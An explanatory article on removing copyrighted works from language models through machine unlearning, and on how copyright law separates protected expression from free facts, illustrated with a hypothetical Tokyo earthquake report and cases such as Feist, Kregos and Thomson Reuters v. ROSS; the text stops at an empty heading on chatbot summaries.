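# Separating protected expression from shared facts when removing copyrighted material from language models

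## What does it mean to remove a copyrighted work from a language model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it. Developers train them on enormous collections of writing, much of it under copyright, and some authors and publishers now want their works removed. Research on machine unlearning looks for ways to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen material, without retraining it from the start. Copyright complicates this task because it gives authors control over how they express something but leaves the facts free for everyone to use.

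Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), who built a test of unlearning called DUSK, imagine a newspaper report that says "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday" and a vaguer Wikipedia account that says "A strong tremor shook the Japanese capital at the start of the week." Suppose a developer has trained a model on both, and the newspaper's publisher asks the developer to remove the report. Afterwards, the model should not reproduce the newspaper's text, but it should still be able to tell a user that an earthquake hit Tokyo.

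The newspaper's sentence is so plain that it contains little anyone could own. Suppose the report had a second sentence: "For eleven seconds the towers of Shinjuku swayed like commuters on the last train." The comparison to commuters is the reporter's own expression, but nobody owns the fact that the towers swayed for eleven seconds.

### Why there is no file to delete

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data includes fairy tales. After "once upon a", the most likely next token is probably "time". A separate step then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the model again. Repeating this process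 can produce a whole essay, and because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce different essays.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A modern model has billions of them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training sets their values. At first the weights are random and the output is meaningless. The training program then feeds in an example, measures how good the model's prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this for each example in the collection.

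When training reaches the words "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck", the program adjusts the weights so that "Tokyo" becomes a little more probable after them. It then adjusts the same weights for other documents, so the report's effect is a very large number of very small changes, mixed with the changes made by everything else in the training data. A developer can find the report in a training dataset and delete it, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody has a clean way to delete it from the weights, where it isn't stored in any one place.

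Even so, models retain some training texts more or less whole. A model has memorized a specific training text when its weights encode the text strongly enough that someone may be able to recover it. Cooper and Grimmelmann require that an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of the original be recoverable, by any means. Extraction is narrower than memorization. It means getting the model to output memorized text word for word or nearly so, usually by entering the opening of a passage and letting the model continue. For example, a user extracts text by entering the first line of the earthquake report and getting back the next three paragraphs, including the part about the commuters.

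A model memorizes a work during training, and extraction happens later, if at all. A failed attempt at extraction is therefore little evidence that the model hasn't memorized the work, since a different prompt might have succeeded. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, though they admit the comparison is imperfect. Google Books permanently keeps some pages of a book out of its search results, but scans of those pages remain in its database.

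Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that models memorize only some of their training data, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand. Much of what training produces is generalization, the ability to apply patterns from many documents to new text. A model can describe the Tokyo earthquake in sentences that no reporter wrote, without needing a stored copy of the report.

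A one-sentence prompt can make a language model produce paragraphs of a training text that the prompt did not contain. This works for some texts and not for others, and only the weights can account for the difference. Some people still doubt that a model contains its training texts in any interesting sense, and they attribute the copying to the person writing the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick contains the day's newspaper too, since one could measure its length precisely enough and convert the digits into the English text of the lead article. But as Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, the instructions for reading the toothpick must already contain the whole article, and one could write such instructions for any text.

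### The model that unlearning tries to match

European privacy law, which lets people ask companies to delete their personal data, prompted the first research on unlearning. Computer scientists wondered what such a request meant for a model already trained on the data. According to *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024), an introduction to the field, the goal is a model that is equivalent to, or at least behaves like, one trained on the same data without the material to be unlearned.

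The forget set is the collection of texts whose effect an unlearning method has to remove, and the retain set is the collection whose effect it has to preserve. In the example, the forget set is the newspaper report. The retain set includes the Wikipedia article and, in principle, all the other training texts, though in practice developers use a sample. The retrained model is the one developers would get by training from scratch without the forget set, and it is the usual standard for perfect unlearning.

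Although retraining is the standard, it throws away all the computing that went into the existing model, and the next publisher's request would mean doing it again. Liu suggests that a company could save up requests and satisfy them together when it next trains a model anyway. Retraining also requires someone to work out what to leave out, and Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. Unlearning methods avoid full retraining, typically by giving the existing model a short extra round of training, but someone still has to identify the material to remove. And without a retrained model for comparison, nobody can usually check how closely a large commercial model matches one after unlearning.

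### Removal and suppression

Researchers use "unlearning" to mean both removal and suppression. Removal changes the weights so that they no longer carry the influence of the text, while suppression may leave that influence in place but keeps the text from reaching users. The simplest kind of suppression is an output filter, which is software outside the model that checks each answer and blocks the ones that match protected text. A company that uses a filter to block the earthquake report must keep the report, or something derived from it, in its system so that the filter can recognize it.

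Not every method that alters a model's weights counts as removal. A developer can train a model further until the line about commuters becomes very improbable, but a cleverer prompt might still bring it back. Bogen and colleagues class such edits as suppression, because they make an output less likely without guaranteeing anything about what the weights still encode. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, sort methods by what their designers intend. They therefore class many of the same edits as removal, although they add that these may in practice work like suppression. Bogen and colleagues' stricter usage seems better here, because a designer's intention is not evidence of what the weights encode.

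Removal is also hard to verify. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense (2026)* warns that the knowledge is not necessarily gone when a model stops producing the targeted material. A finished product may also combine the model with a search engine, stored conversations and other tools. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that tests of the model cannot yet establish removal across all of these. For example, a developer could remove the earthquake report completely from the weights and still serve it to users from a search index.

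How much this matters depends on the complaint. A publisher who objects to readers getting the article for free may be satisfied with reliable suppression. If a law or a court order required a company to take the report out of the model's training data, even reliable suppression would probably not be enough.

### Why facts get in the way

Facts would be a problem even for a developer with a perfect removal tool, because the same fact appears in many documents. Liu gives the example that Biden is the US president, which in 2024 appeared in news articles, books and casual text messages. The Tokyo earthquake would also be in other newspapers, official bulletins, thousands of posts and Wikipedia. Training on each of these documents moved the weights towards the same fact. Removing the newspaper's contribution should leave the others intact, and a model retrained without the report would still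 have the fact. A method that instead trains the model away from the report's sentences can weaken the association between the earthquake and Tokyo, even where the model learned it from other documents.

Next-token training doesn't learn facts separately from wording. When training on a reporter's account of an earthquake makes "Shinjuku" more probable after "the towers of", the same adjustment reflects a little of where the buildings swayed and a little of how the reporter described it. The word "eleven" gives a fact about the earthquake and is also the second word of the reporter's sentence. One therefore cannot sort the words of the report into fact and expression and then have an unlearning method remove only the expression.

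Wording also spreads across documents, though less freely than facts. Liu notes that a newspaper cannot list every quotation and reworking of its articles. Songs spread even further. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a file of Python code, a news story about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A removal request specifies the work but not the scattered documents that contain pieces of it, and a forget set made up only of the official copy will miss those documents.

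Jeung and colleagues treat their two sentences as conveying the same core facts, including the earthquake's magnitude, but one gives the figure 6.2 and the other has only "a strong tremor." If no other training document gave the figure, a model retrained without the newspaper report would learn about the earthquake but not its magnitude. The facts that survive retraining therefore depend on what else is in the training data, which the publisher usually cannot inspect.

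### Two goals that look like one

A request to remove the report could mean that the model should be as if it never saw the document, or that it should not reproduce the document's expression. People constantly switch between these two meanings, but the answer to almost every later question about copyright and unlearning depends on which one is meant, including what a court should order and what counts as a passing score on a test.

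A model can meet the first goal and still fail the second. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models, identified passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed some of the deleted passages. In some cases, near-duplicates or shorter fragments of the passage remained in the training data. Other passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable. The same could happen with the earthquake report. A model that was never trained on the newspaper might learn the line about commuters from a blog that quoted it. A model that learned the magnitude from another source might well write "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday" without having seen that sentence, since that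 is the obvious way to put it.

Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licenses, which permit reuse. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had photographed him on outings and shared the pictures.

Meeting the second goal does not guarantee the first either. A model trained on the report may not reproduce it, because a good filter blocks the text or because the report appeared only once in training and the model never memorized it. This is what usually happens with a news article that few people copy.

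The two goals also differ in how they treat facts. Suppose only the newspaper reported the magnitude and the eleven seconds. A model that was never trained on the report should lack both figures, but a model that only avoids reproducing the report's expression can state them, as long as it leaves out the commuters. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so the second goal seems closer to what the law protects, though a publisher who objects to the training itself may insist on the first.

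Researchers have not settled on one meaning of removal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning (2026)* includes a test for what it calls the copyright scenario, in which a model scores better the less it can answer factual questions about the text it was supposed to forget. Jha and colleagues, also writing about copyrighted works, count the loss of such answers as damage. An unlearned model that correctly answers "Tokyo" when asked where the earthquake struck would therefore fail under the first approach and succeed under the second.

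## Which parts of a text does copyright leave free for everyone?

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however an author describes or illustrates it. Lawyers call this line between ideas and wording the idea-expression distinction. Facts are not on the list, but courts leave them free too, mainly because someone who reports a fact, such as a newspaper, did not create it.

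When Congress enacted section 102(b) in 1976, judges had been separating ideas from expression for about a century. The section gives little guidance on how to do this, so most of the law is still in court decisions.

### Account books and stage plays

Charles Selden published a book that explained a new way of keeping accounts and included blank forms with ruled columns and headings. W. C. M. Baker later sold account books with similar forms, and Selden's widow sued. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879 term), the Supreme Court held that the copyright covered Selden's explanation of the system but not the system itself, which only a patent could have protected. Nobody could use the system without forms much like Selden's, so the Court also left similar forms free for anyone to use.

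A plot is harder to separate from a play than a bookkeeping method is from the prose that explains it. Anne Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a comedy in which a Jewish man marries an Irish Catholic woman and their fathers quarrel. She sued Universal Pictures over *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film with a similar marriage and similar fathers. In 1930 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against her in *Nichols v. Universal*.

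In Nichols v. Universal Pictures, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people can describe any play at increasing levels of generality, until hardly anything remains but the theme. Beyond some point, a description takes only the playwright's ideas. Hand wrote of that point, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Universal had taken a feud between two families, a marriage, a reconciliation and some stock comic fathers, and Hand thought these too general for Nichols to own.

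The earthquake report can also be described in more or less detail. One could say that a disaster struck a city, that an earthquake shook Tokyo, or that a 6.2 magnitude earthquake shook the towers of Shinjuku for eleven seconds. With a play, each added detail brings the description closer to what the playwright made up. But the details of a news report are mostly facts, so a description can be very detailed without taking anything that belongs to the reporter.

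### Facts that only one author found

Rural Telephone Service, a small Kansas phone company, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist Publications wanted the listings for a directory covering a larger area, and when Rural refused a license, Feist used them anyway. Its directory contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four fake ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

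In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled for Feist even though it had copied from Rural. The Court held that copyright requires originality, meaning that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. It compared people who compile facts to census takers, who do not create the population figures they report. It also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some courts had protected compilations as a reward for hard work.

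A compilation can still be original in which facts it includes or how it arranges them, but Rural's phone book listed everybody in alphabetical order. A newspaper's list of every strong Tokyo earthquake since 1900, in order of date, would be unoriginal for the same reason. Choosing the five earthquakes that did most to shape the city takes judgment, so if the newspaper ran those five in a sidebar to its earthquake report, it might be able to stop a rival from copying the selection. The rival could still write about any of the five.

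Copyright leaves a fact free to use even if only one person has it. In 1979 *The Nation*, a political magazine, obtained the unpublished manuscript of former president Gerald Ford's memoir and ran a 2,250-word article on it that included at least 300 of Ford's own words. *Time*, which had bought the right to print excerpts first, cancelled its deal. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* because of the quotations. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "no author may copyright his ideas or the facts he narrates." The magazine infringed by taking passages "whose power lies in the author's individualized expression", such as Ford's portraits of public figures.

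The eleven-second figure in the earthquake report is therefore as free to use as the earthquake's location, even if no other newspaper printed it and a model retrained without the report would lose it. A narrow doctrine outside copyright, which began with a 1918 dispute between two wire services, sometimes stops competitors from free-riding on fresh news.

Courts extend this freedom to an author's theories about what happened. A. A. Hoehling spent years researching the 1937 Hindenburg disaster and concluded that a crew member, Eric Spehl, had sabotaged the airship. Universal later released a film built on much the same theory, and Hoehling sued. In *Hoehling v. Universal* (1980), the Second Circuit held that anyone may use a historical theory, even a speculative one. Otherwise, later historians would have to avoid the explanations of earlier ones. Copyright can protect a novelist's inventions,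 however, because the novelist created them.

Hoehling also complained that the film repeated scenes from his book, including one in a German beer hall. The court treated these as *scènes à faire* (French for "scenes that must be done"), which are incidents, characters and settings that are "indispensable, or at least standard, in the treatment of a given topic". Nobody can therefore own the use of a beer hall in a story about Germans in the 1930s. News reports have stock scenes too. If the earthquake report said that office workers ran into the street and stood looking up at the buildings, another reporter, or a novelist who had never been to Tokyo, could describe the same scene without infringing copyright.

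### Outside the United States

Most countries have accepted a similar distinction by treaty. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, extends copyright to "expressions and not to ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". Under Article 10(2), protection for an original compilation does not cover the data in it.

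The EU's Court of Justice puts more weight on originality. It asks whether a text is "the author's own intellectual creation", meaning that the author made free and creative choices in writing it. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company scanned newspapers for its clients' keywords and stored each keyword with the five words on either side. The Court said that single words are not an author's intellectual creation, but that an author can show creativity in choosing and combining them. An eleven-word extract could therefore contain protected expression, and the Danish courts had to decide whether these extracts did. A developer cannot assume that an extract is safe in Europe just because it is short.

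The same test can leave long texts unprotected. In *Funke Medien* (2019), a German newspaper group had published leaked military reports on operations in Afghanistan, and the German government sued for copyright infringement. The Court of Justice told the German courts to consider whether the information in the reports dictated their wording so completely that the two were inseparable. If so, the reports were not original. American courts have a separate doctrine for cases where information and wording cannot be separated.

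### When a fact has only a few wordings

Some facts can be worded in only a few ways. Anyone who owned all those wordings would in effect own the fact, so American courts say the idea and its expression have merged. They refuse to protect the wording, or protect it only against nearly identical copying.

To apply merger, a court must decide what idea or fact the passage conveys and how many ways another writer could realistically convey it. If there are many, the author keeps control of the wording. There are few ways to write "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday." Another writer could replace "struck" with "hit" or put Monday first, but after perhaps a dozen natural versions, any others would sound strange.

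The plaintiff in *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967) had written rules for a sales contest, one of which told entrants to print their name, address and social security number on a boxtop or a sheet of paper. Procter & Gamble used almost the same rule in a contest for Tide. The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, accepted that the rule could be written in more than one way but still decided for Procter & Gamble. It reasoned that if copyright covered such simple instructions, which can be worded in only a handful of ways, a few people could claim all the possible wordings and leave none for anyone else.

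The Second Circuit found more room for choice in *Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991). George Kregos had designed a form that newspapers could print before a baseball game, with nine statistics about each starting pitcher. When the Associated Press published a nearly identical form, it argued that the idea and the expression had merged. The court pointed out that even if there were only 20 statistics to choose from, there would be 167,960 ways of choosing nine:

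$$\binom{20}{9} = \frac{20!}{9!\,11!} = 167{,}960$$

Whether an idea merges with its expression depends on how narrowly the idea is described. With a narrow enough description, any sentence merges with its idea. If Kregos's idea was that past statistics help to predict a game, there were thousands of ways to express it, but if it was that these particular nine statistics are the best predictors, there was only one. The court declined to use the narrow description for Kregos's form because his selection of statistics reflected his own opinion about pitching, and protecting it would not stop anyone from using statistics to predict games.

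Courts also disagree about when to apply merger. In *Morrissey*, merger meant that the copyright did not cover the rule at all. In *Kregos*, the Second Circuit preferred to treat the work as copyrightable and consider merger when deciding whether the defendant's copying infringed. The judges thought that comparing two actual texts would show more realistically whether protecting the wording would also protect the idea.

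*Morrissey* is easier for a developer compiling a forget set to apply, because under it nobody owns the magnitude sentence and the developer can remove it from the set permanently. If merger only excuses particular acts of copying, whether the copying is excused may depend on what the model outputs and how closely it follows the original. The excuse would be strong for output that states the magnitude in the obvious words, but weaker for output that repeats forty such sentences in the newspaper's order. This second reading is less convenient, but it probably suits language models better because they can produce both kinds of output.

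### Numbers that are partly opinions

A number seems to be the plainest case of merger, since the only sensible way to write 6.2 is "6.2", although some numbers involve a good deal of judgment. In 1994 the Second Circuit protected a guide to used-car values because its editors had used their own expertise to predict the values. In 2007 it refused to protect the settlement prices that a commodities exchange set at the end of each trading day, reasoning that the market determined essentially one correct price to report.

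In September 2026, the same court had to decide where diamond prices fell between these two cases. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Rapaport v. Nivoda* (2026) summarizes the dispute. Rapaport sells subscribers a weekly list of diamond prices, sorted by attributes such as size, color and clarity. It accused Nivoda, an online diamond marketplace, of copying the prices and showing customers how its own compared. The trial court dismissed the case because it thought the market price of a given diamond could be expressed in only one way, as a number.

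The Second Circuit vacated that decision on September 4. Rapaport claims to set its prices by expert opinion and proprietary methods, and the judges held that the trial court could not apply merger before anyone had established how the company produced the list. If a price is Rapaport's opinion of what a diamond should fetch, another expert might well give a different figure. The ruling sends the case back and leaves open whether the prices are protected. Nivoda can still argue merger on fuller evidence or win on other grounds, such as fair use.

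Seismologists estimate magnitudes too, and agencies often publish slightly different figures for the same earthquake. But *Rapaport* would be weak support for a claim to own the figure "6.2". An agency presents that figure as a measurement of the earthquake, and *Hoehling* suggests that courts will treat as fact what an author presents as fact. A newspaper's own score for how well prepared each district was would be closer to the diamond prices in *Rapaport*.

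### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The hardest recent test of these doctrines involves Westlaw's headnotes, which are even drier than news reports. Westlaw is a database, owned by Thomson Reuters, that lawyers pay to search for court opinions. Its editors write the headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote appears above the opinion and links to the passage it came from. Anyone may copy the opinions themselves, and Thomson Reuters claims copyright only in what its editors add.

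The startup ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a competitor to Westlaw that answered lawyers' questions in plain language. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves describes how Westlaw's headnotes ended up in ROSS's training data. ROSS already had about ten million judicial opinions but lacked examples showing its program which passages answer which questions, so it hired LegalEase Solutions to write them.

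LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save effort, the drafters turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. If a headnote said that a landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach gives up the right to evict, the drafters would ask whether that was true, using the same words. The passage labeled great was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the memos reused the editors' matching of points to passages as well as their wording. ROSS then converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its program on them. The program showed users only passages from opinions and wrote no text of its own.

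Thomson Reuters sued, and the case went to Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge. In 2023, Bibas largely declined to decide the case without a trial, but he changed his mind in February 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, his 2025 ruling was the first by a US court to reach a conclusion on fair use in AI training.

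To show infringement, Thomson Reuters had to show that the drafters copied from the headnotes and not from the opinions beneath them. A memo question that resembled both was weak evidence, since the drafter might have taken the words from the judge. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose memo questions closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas compared all three texts for each headnote and found that 2,243 of the questions were so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could have denied the copying. Frankfurt Kurnit noted that Bibas did not need an expert to decide whether the copying went far enough to infringe, because judges are themselves ordinary users of headnotes. On appeal, ROSS no longer disputed LegalEase's copying or its own responsibility for it.

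ROSS still disputed that the headnotes were protected at all. It asked the appeals court, "Is a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding copyrightable?" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*). In September 2025, ROSS told the judges that such a passage was not (Law360, *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ*, 2025).

Bibas had held that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion can be original. The ruling, as quoted in the ABA Journal, compares the editor to a sculptor, who makes something new from a block of marble by "choosing what to cut away and what to leave in place". In Bibas's view, picking one sentence out of a long opinion expresses the editor's idea of what matters in it.

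Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms*, written on behalf of six developers of legal tools, rejected the comparison of a judicial opinion to raw marble. They argued that the judge has already carved the marble, so a headnote editor is more like an artist who copies details from a finished statue as faithfully as possible. They added that hard work alone does not earn copyright under *Feist*, and that an editor who got creative would risk misstating the law. Thomson Reuters's own guidelines give this argument some support, since they ask editors to keep headnotes under 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language.

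According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters answered that the Supreme Court had repeatedly recognized headnotes as copyrightable, and that ROSS could have built its product from the opinions it already had. The second point is more about whether ROSS needed to copy than whether an editor was creative, but it matters for merger because a drafter with the whole opinion at hand could have chosen other words.

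The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, heard the case in June 2026. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the argument on fair use, a defense that excuses some copying of protected expression. They ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held the headnotes copyrightable because the undisputed evidence showed a "creative spark" in them. The panel also rejected ROSS's fair use defense, holding that ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Thomson Reuters's own while aspiring to compete with it directly.

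### The dispute over merger in ROSS

Bibas rejected merger because "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions", and the appeals court let that result stand. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen objected that the panel got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Authors Alliance had filed a brief supporting ROSS.

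Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein had made a detailed case for merger a year earlier. They argued that a headnote often has only a few natural wordings, because it has to state one specific point from one case briefly and accurately. If Thomson Reuters owns the obvious wording, it comes close to owning the point of law. They conceded that there is usually more than one way to say something in English, especially for a writer who doesn't mind "verbal gymnastics".

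The same problem arose in *Kregos*. There are many ways to say that a landlord can lose the right to evict by accepting rent, but few ways to say it briefly, faithfully and in something close to the judge's language. Malone and Gebhard-Koenigstein define the idea in the second, narrower way, which includes requirements of brevity and style that come partly from Thomson Reuters's guidelines rather than from the law being described. Another publisher could state the same point in three looser sentences.

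Their argument is persuasive for headnotes that repeat a judge's sentence, because the editor added no words. It is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes on which the court based its decision. Those differed noticeably from the opinions, so each had at least two possible wordings, the judge's and the editor's. Two is not many, and the court in *Morrissey* denied protection even though other wordings existed. But ROSS's drafters used the editor's wording when they could have used the judge's for free.

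The decision makes a forget set harder to draw up. If a one-sentence summary of a legal rule can be protected, so can many plain, accurate sentences in newspapers and textbooks, and a developer cannot assume that dry prose is free to use. The ruling binds the federal trial courts in the Third Circuit, but the full Third Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change it. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reported that ROSS asked for more time, until November 3, to seek a rehearing by the full court. ROSS argues in its petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

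### Sorting the earthquake report

Under US law, the parts of the earthquake report would probably fall out as follows.

| Part of the report | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That a 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday | Free | It is a fact, whoever reports it |
| The words "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday" | Merged | There are few other natural ways to say it |
| That the towers of Shinjuku swayed for eleven seconds | Free | It is a fact, even if only this newspaper reported it |
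| The words "swayed like commuters on the last train" | Protected | The reporter chose the image and the wording |
| Office workers running into the street and looking up | Free | It is a fact here, and a stock scene in fiction |
| The choice of five earthquakes that shaped the city | Protected, but thinly | The selection takes judgment, but each earthquake is a fact |

*ROSS* makes the second row less certain. A publisher could argue that its reporter chose what to put in the first sentence, much as a Westlaw editor chooses what to put in a headnote. The counterargument is that almost any reporter would open with the size, place and day of an earthquake, whereas the 2,243 headnotes departed from wording that was already available.

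The simile "like commuters on the last train" is the clearest case of expression in the article, but it is only six words long. The US Copyright Office does not register short phrases on their own, and a court might find that copying only those six words is too little to infringe. The newspaper's claim gets stronger as a model reproduces more of the article, including the reporter's other images, the order of the paragraphs and the transitions between them, much of which a list of protected phrases would leave out.

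Such a list would also miss a model's sentence like "Shinjuku's high-rises rocked for eleven seconds, like passengers on a night train." Anyone may report that the buildings rocked for eleven seconds. The comparison is the reporter's, though most of its words are new, and whether the model has copied too much depends on the test that courts call substantial similarity.

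## When does a summary or paraphrase copy protected expression?

Copying can infringe even when almost none of the words match. Learned Hand reasoned in *Nichols* that if copyright covered only the literal text, a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. A novelist or publisher can therefore complain about a chatbot's summaries as well as its quotations.

In US law, the copyright owner must prove that the defendant copied from the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's protected expression. The developer of a language model usually trained it on the work, so copying is rarely in much doubt and most of the argument is about similarity.

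### How courts compare two texts

Federal courts in New York start with the ordinary observer test, which usually asks whether an average person "would overlook any dissimilarities between the works" and conclude that one copied the other. Judge Sidney Stein, who sits on the federal trial court in Manhattan, gives this version in his *Opinion* (2025) in *New York Times v. Microsoft*.

This test works badly for texts that mix protected and unprotected material. A reader comparing the earthquake report with a rival's account would notice the same city, magnitude and number of seconds, and might well conclude that the rival had copied. For such works, the New York courts use a "more discerning" observer, who ignores the unprotected material and compares only the rest.

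The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, splits the comparison into two parts. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of specific features, which for a story include its plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. Experts can testify about these features, and the judge sets aside the unprotected ones. Under the intrinsic test, a jury decides whether an ordinary reader would find the works similar in their overall concept and feel. The copyright owner has to satisfy both tests, so a judge who finds too little similarity under the extrinsic test can end the case without a trial.

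The EU's Court of Justice uses a shorter test. In *Mio* and *konektra* (2025), two furniture disputes, it held that the question is whether creative elements of the original are recognizable in the later product, not whether the two products give a similar overall impression.

The most explicit procedure comes from a software case. A programmer who left Computer Associates for a rival, Altai, took source code with him and used it in one of Altai's products. After Computer Associates sued, Altai had other programmers rewrite the copied parts without looking at the old code. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit considered whether the rewritten program still copied the structure of the original. It set out three steps, abstraction, filtration and comparison, and ruled that the rewritten version did not infringe.

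New York judges still usually apply the more discerning observer test to books and articles. But the steps in *Altai* spell out what that observer has to do, so they are a good way to check a paraphrase by hand.

### A paraphrase, step by step

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the earthquake like this: "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake hit Tokyo on Monday. Shinjuku's high-rises rocked for eleven seconds, like passengers on a night train, while office workers ran into the street and stared up at them."

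Abstraction means describing the original at several levels of detail, as Hand did with plays. For the earthquake report, the most general level is that a disaster struck a city. The next levels are the particular facts, then the comparison of the towers to commuters, and finally the reporter's exact words.

Filtration removes what copyright doesn't protect at each level. This includes the idea of a disaster, all the facts, and the obvious wording of the first sentence. It also includes the general idea of comparing a building to something that sways, which any writer can use. The particular image of commuters on the last train remains, along with the reporter's other phrasing and any original selection and ordering of the article's material.

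The court then compares what remains of the article with the chatbot's answer. Filtering has already removed nearly everything the two texts share, but the chatbot's "like passengers on a night train" is still recognizably the reporter's image with the nouns changed. Courts next consider how much protected material the defendant took and how important it was to the original. One simile from a full-length article is probably too little to infringe. An answer that reworked eight of the reporter's ten images in the same order would probably be too much, even if it never repeated six words in a row. If the chatbot had left out the train simile, it could still have given the user every fact without copying any of the reporter's protected expression.

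### Invented details

Suppose the same passage came from a novel about an earthquake that never happened. Filtration would remove much less, because the novelist made up both the earthquake measurement and the timing of the towers.

A reader can still ask how long the towers swayed, and the right answer is "eleven seconds". A detail like this is a fictional fact, meaning something an author invented that people can ask about as if it were a fact. Under *Feist*, real facts are not protected because nobody creates them, but that reason doesn't apply to a number a novelist invented. Nobody would win a lawsuit over the copying of one invented number, but a claim over a few hundred invented details could succeed.

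*The Seinfeld Aptitude Test* was a book of 643 quiz questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, such as what candy Kramer eats while watching an operation. Only 41 of the questions or answers contained dialogue from the show, and the publisher argued that the rest tested facts about it. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit disagreed. It said that the actors' names would be facts, but that what happens to the characters is "fictitious expression created by Seinfeld's authors". Although each question took very little, the court added up what they took from the whole series, found substantial similarity and rejected the publisher's fair use defense.

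The lawsuit over a Harry Potter lexicon had a more mixed result. Steven Vander Ark, a fan, ran a website that catalogued the creatures, spells, places and characters in J. K. Rowling's novels, and RDR Books planned to print it as an encyclopedia with more than 2,400 entries. In *Warner Bros. v. RDR Books* (2008), a New York trial judge followed *Castle Rock* and held that the entries were substantially similar to the novels because Rowling had invented what they reported.

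On fair use, however, the judge accepted that a reference guide has a different purpose from a novel and that Rowling had no right to control every guide to her books. RDR lost mainly because the lexicon used more of her wording than a reference guide needed, especially from two short companion books that she had written as reference works. The judge blocked publication and awarded the minimum damages of $6,750. Vander Ark published a revised guide the next year, with less copying and more commentary.

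*Castle Rock* makes it risky for a chatbot to answer hundreds of questions about one novel, even in its own words. *RDR Books* suggests that such a chatbot has a fair use defense, and that the defense is stronger when the chatbot repeats less of the novelist's wording.

Neither case involved retelling a whole plot, but the Second Circuit had ruled in 1993 against a guidebook that retold the first season of *Twin Peaks* in great detail. A sentence saying that a boy learns he is a wizard and goes to a school for magic is far more general, and by Hand's reasoning it copies only an idea.

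Copyright can also protect a character apart from any particular story. Hand wrote in *Nichols* that the less developed a character is, the less protection it gets. The Ninth Circuit now asks whether the character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, stays recognizable from one appearance to the next, and is especially distinctive. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), it held that Batman's car met this standard, so a man who built and sold replicas had infringed. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), it refused to protect the Moodsters, five color-coded characters who each stood for an emotion and whose names and appearance kept changing. A chatbot that writes a new adventure for a well-developed character could therefore infringe without retelling any existing scene.

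### Summaries written by chatbots

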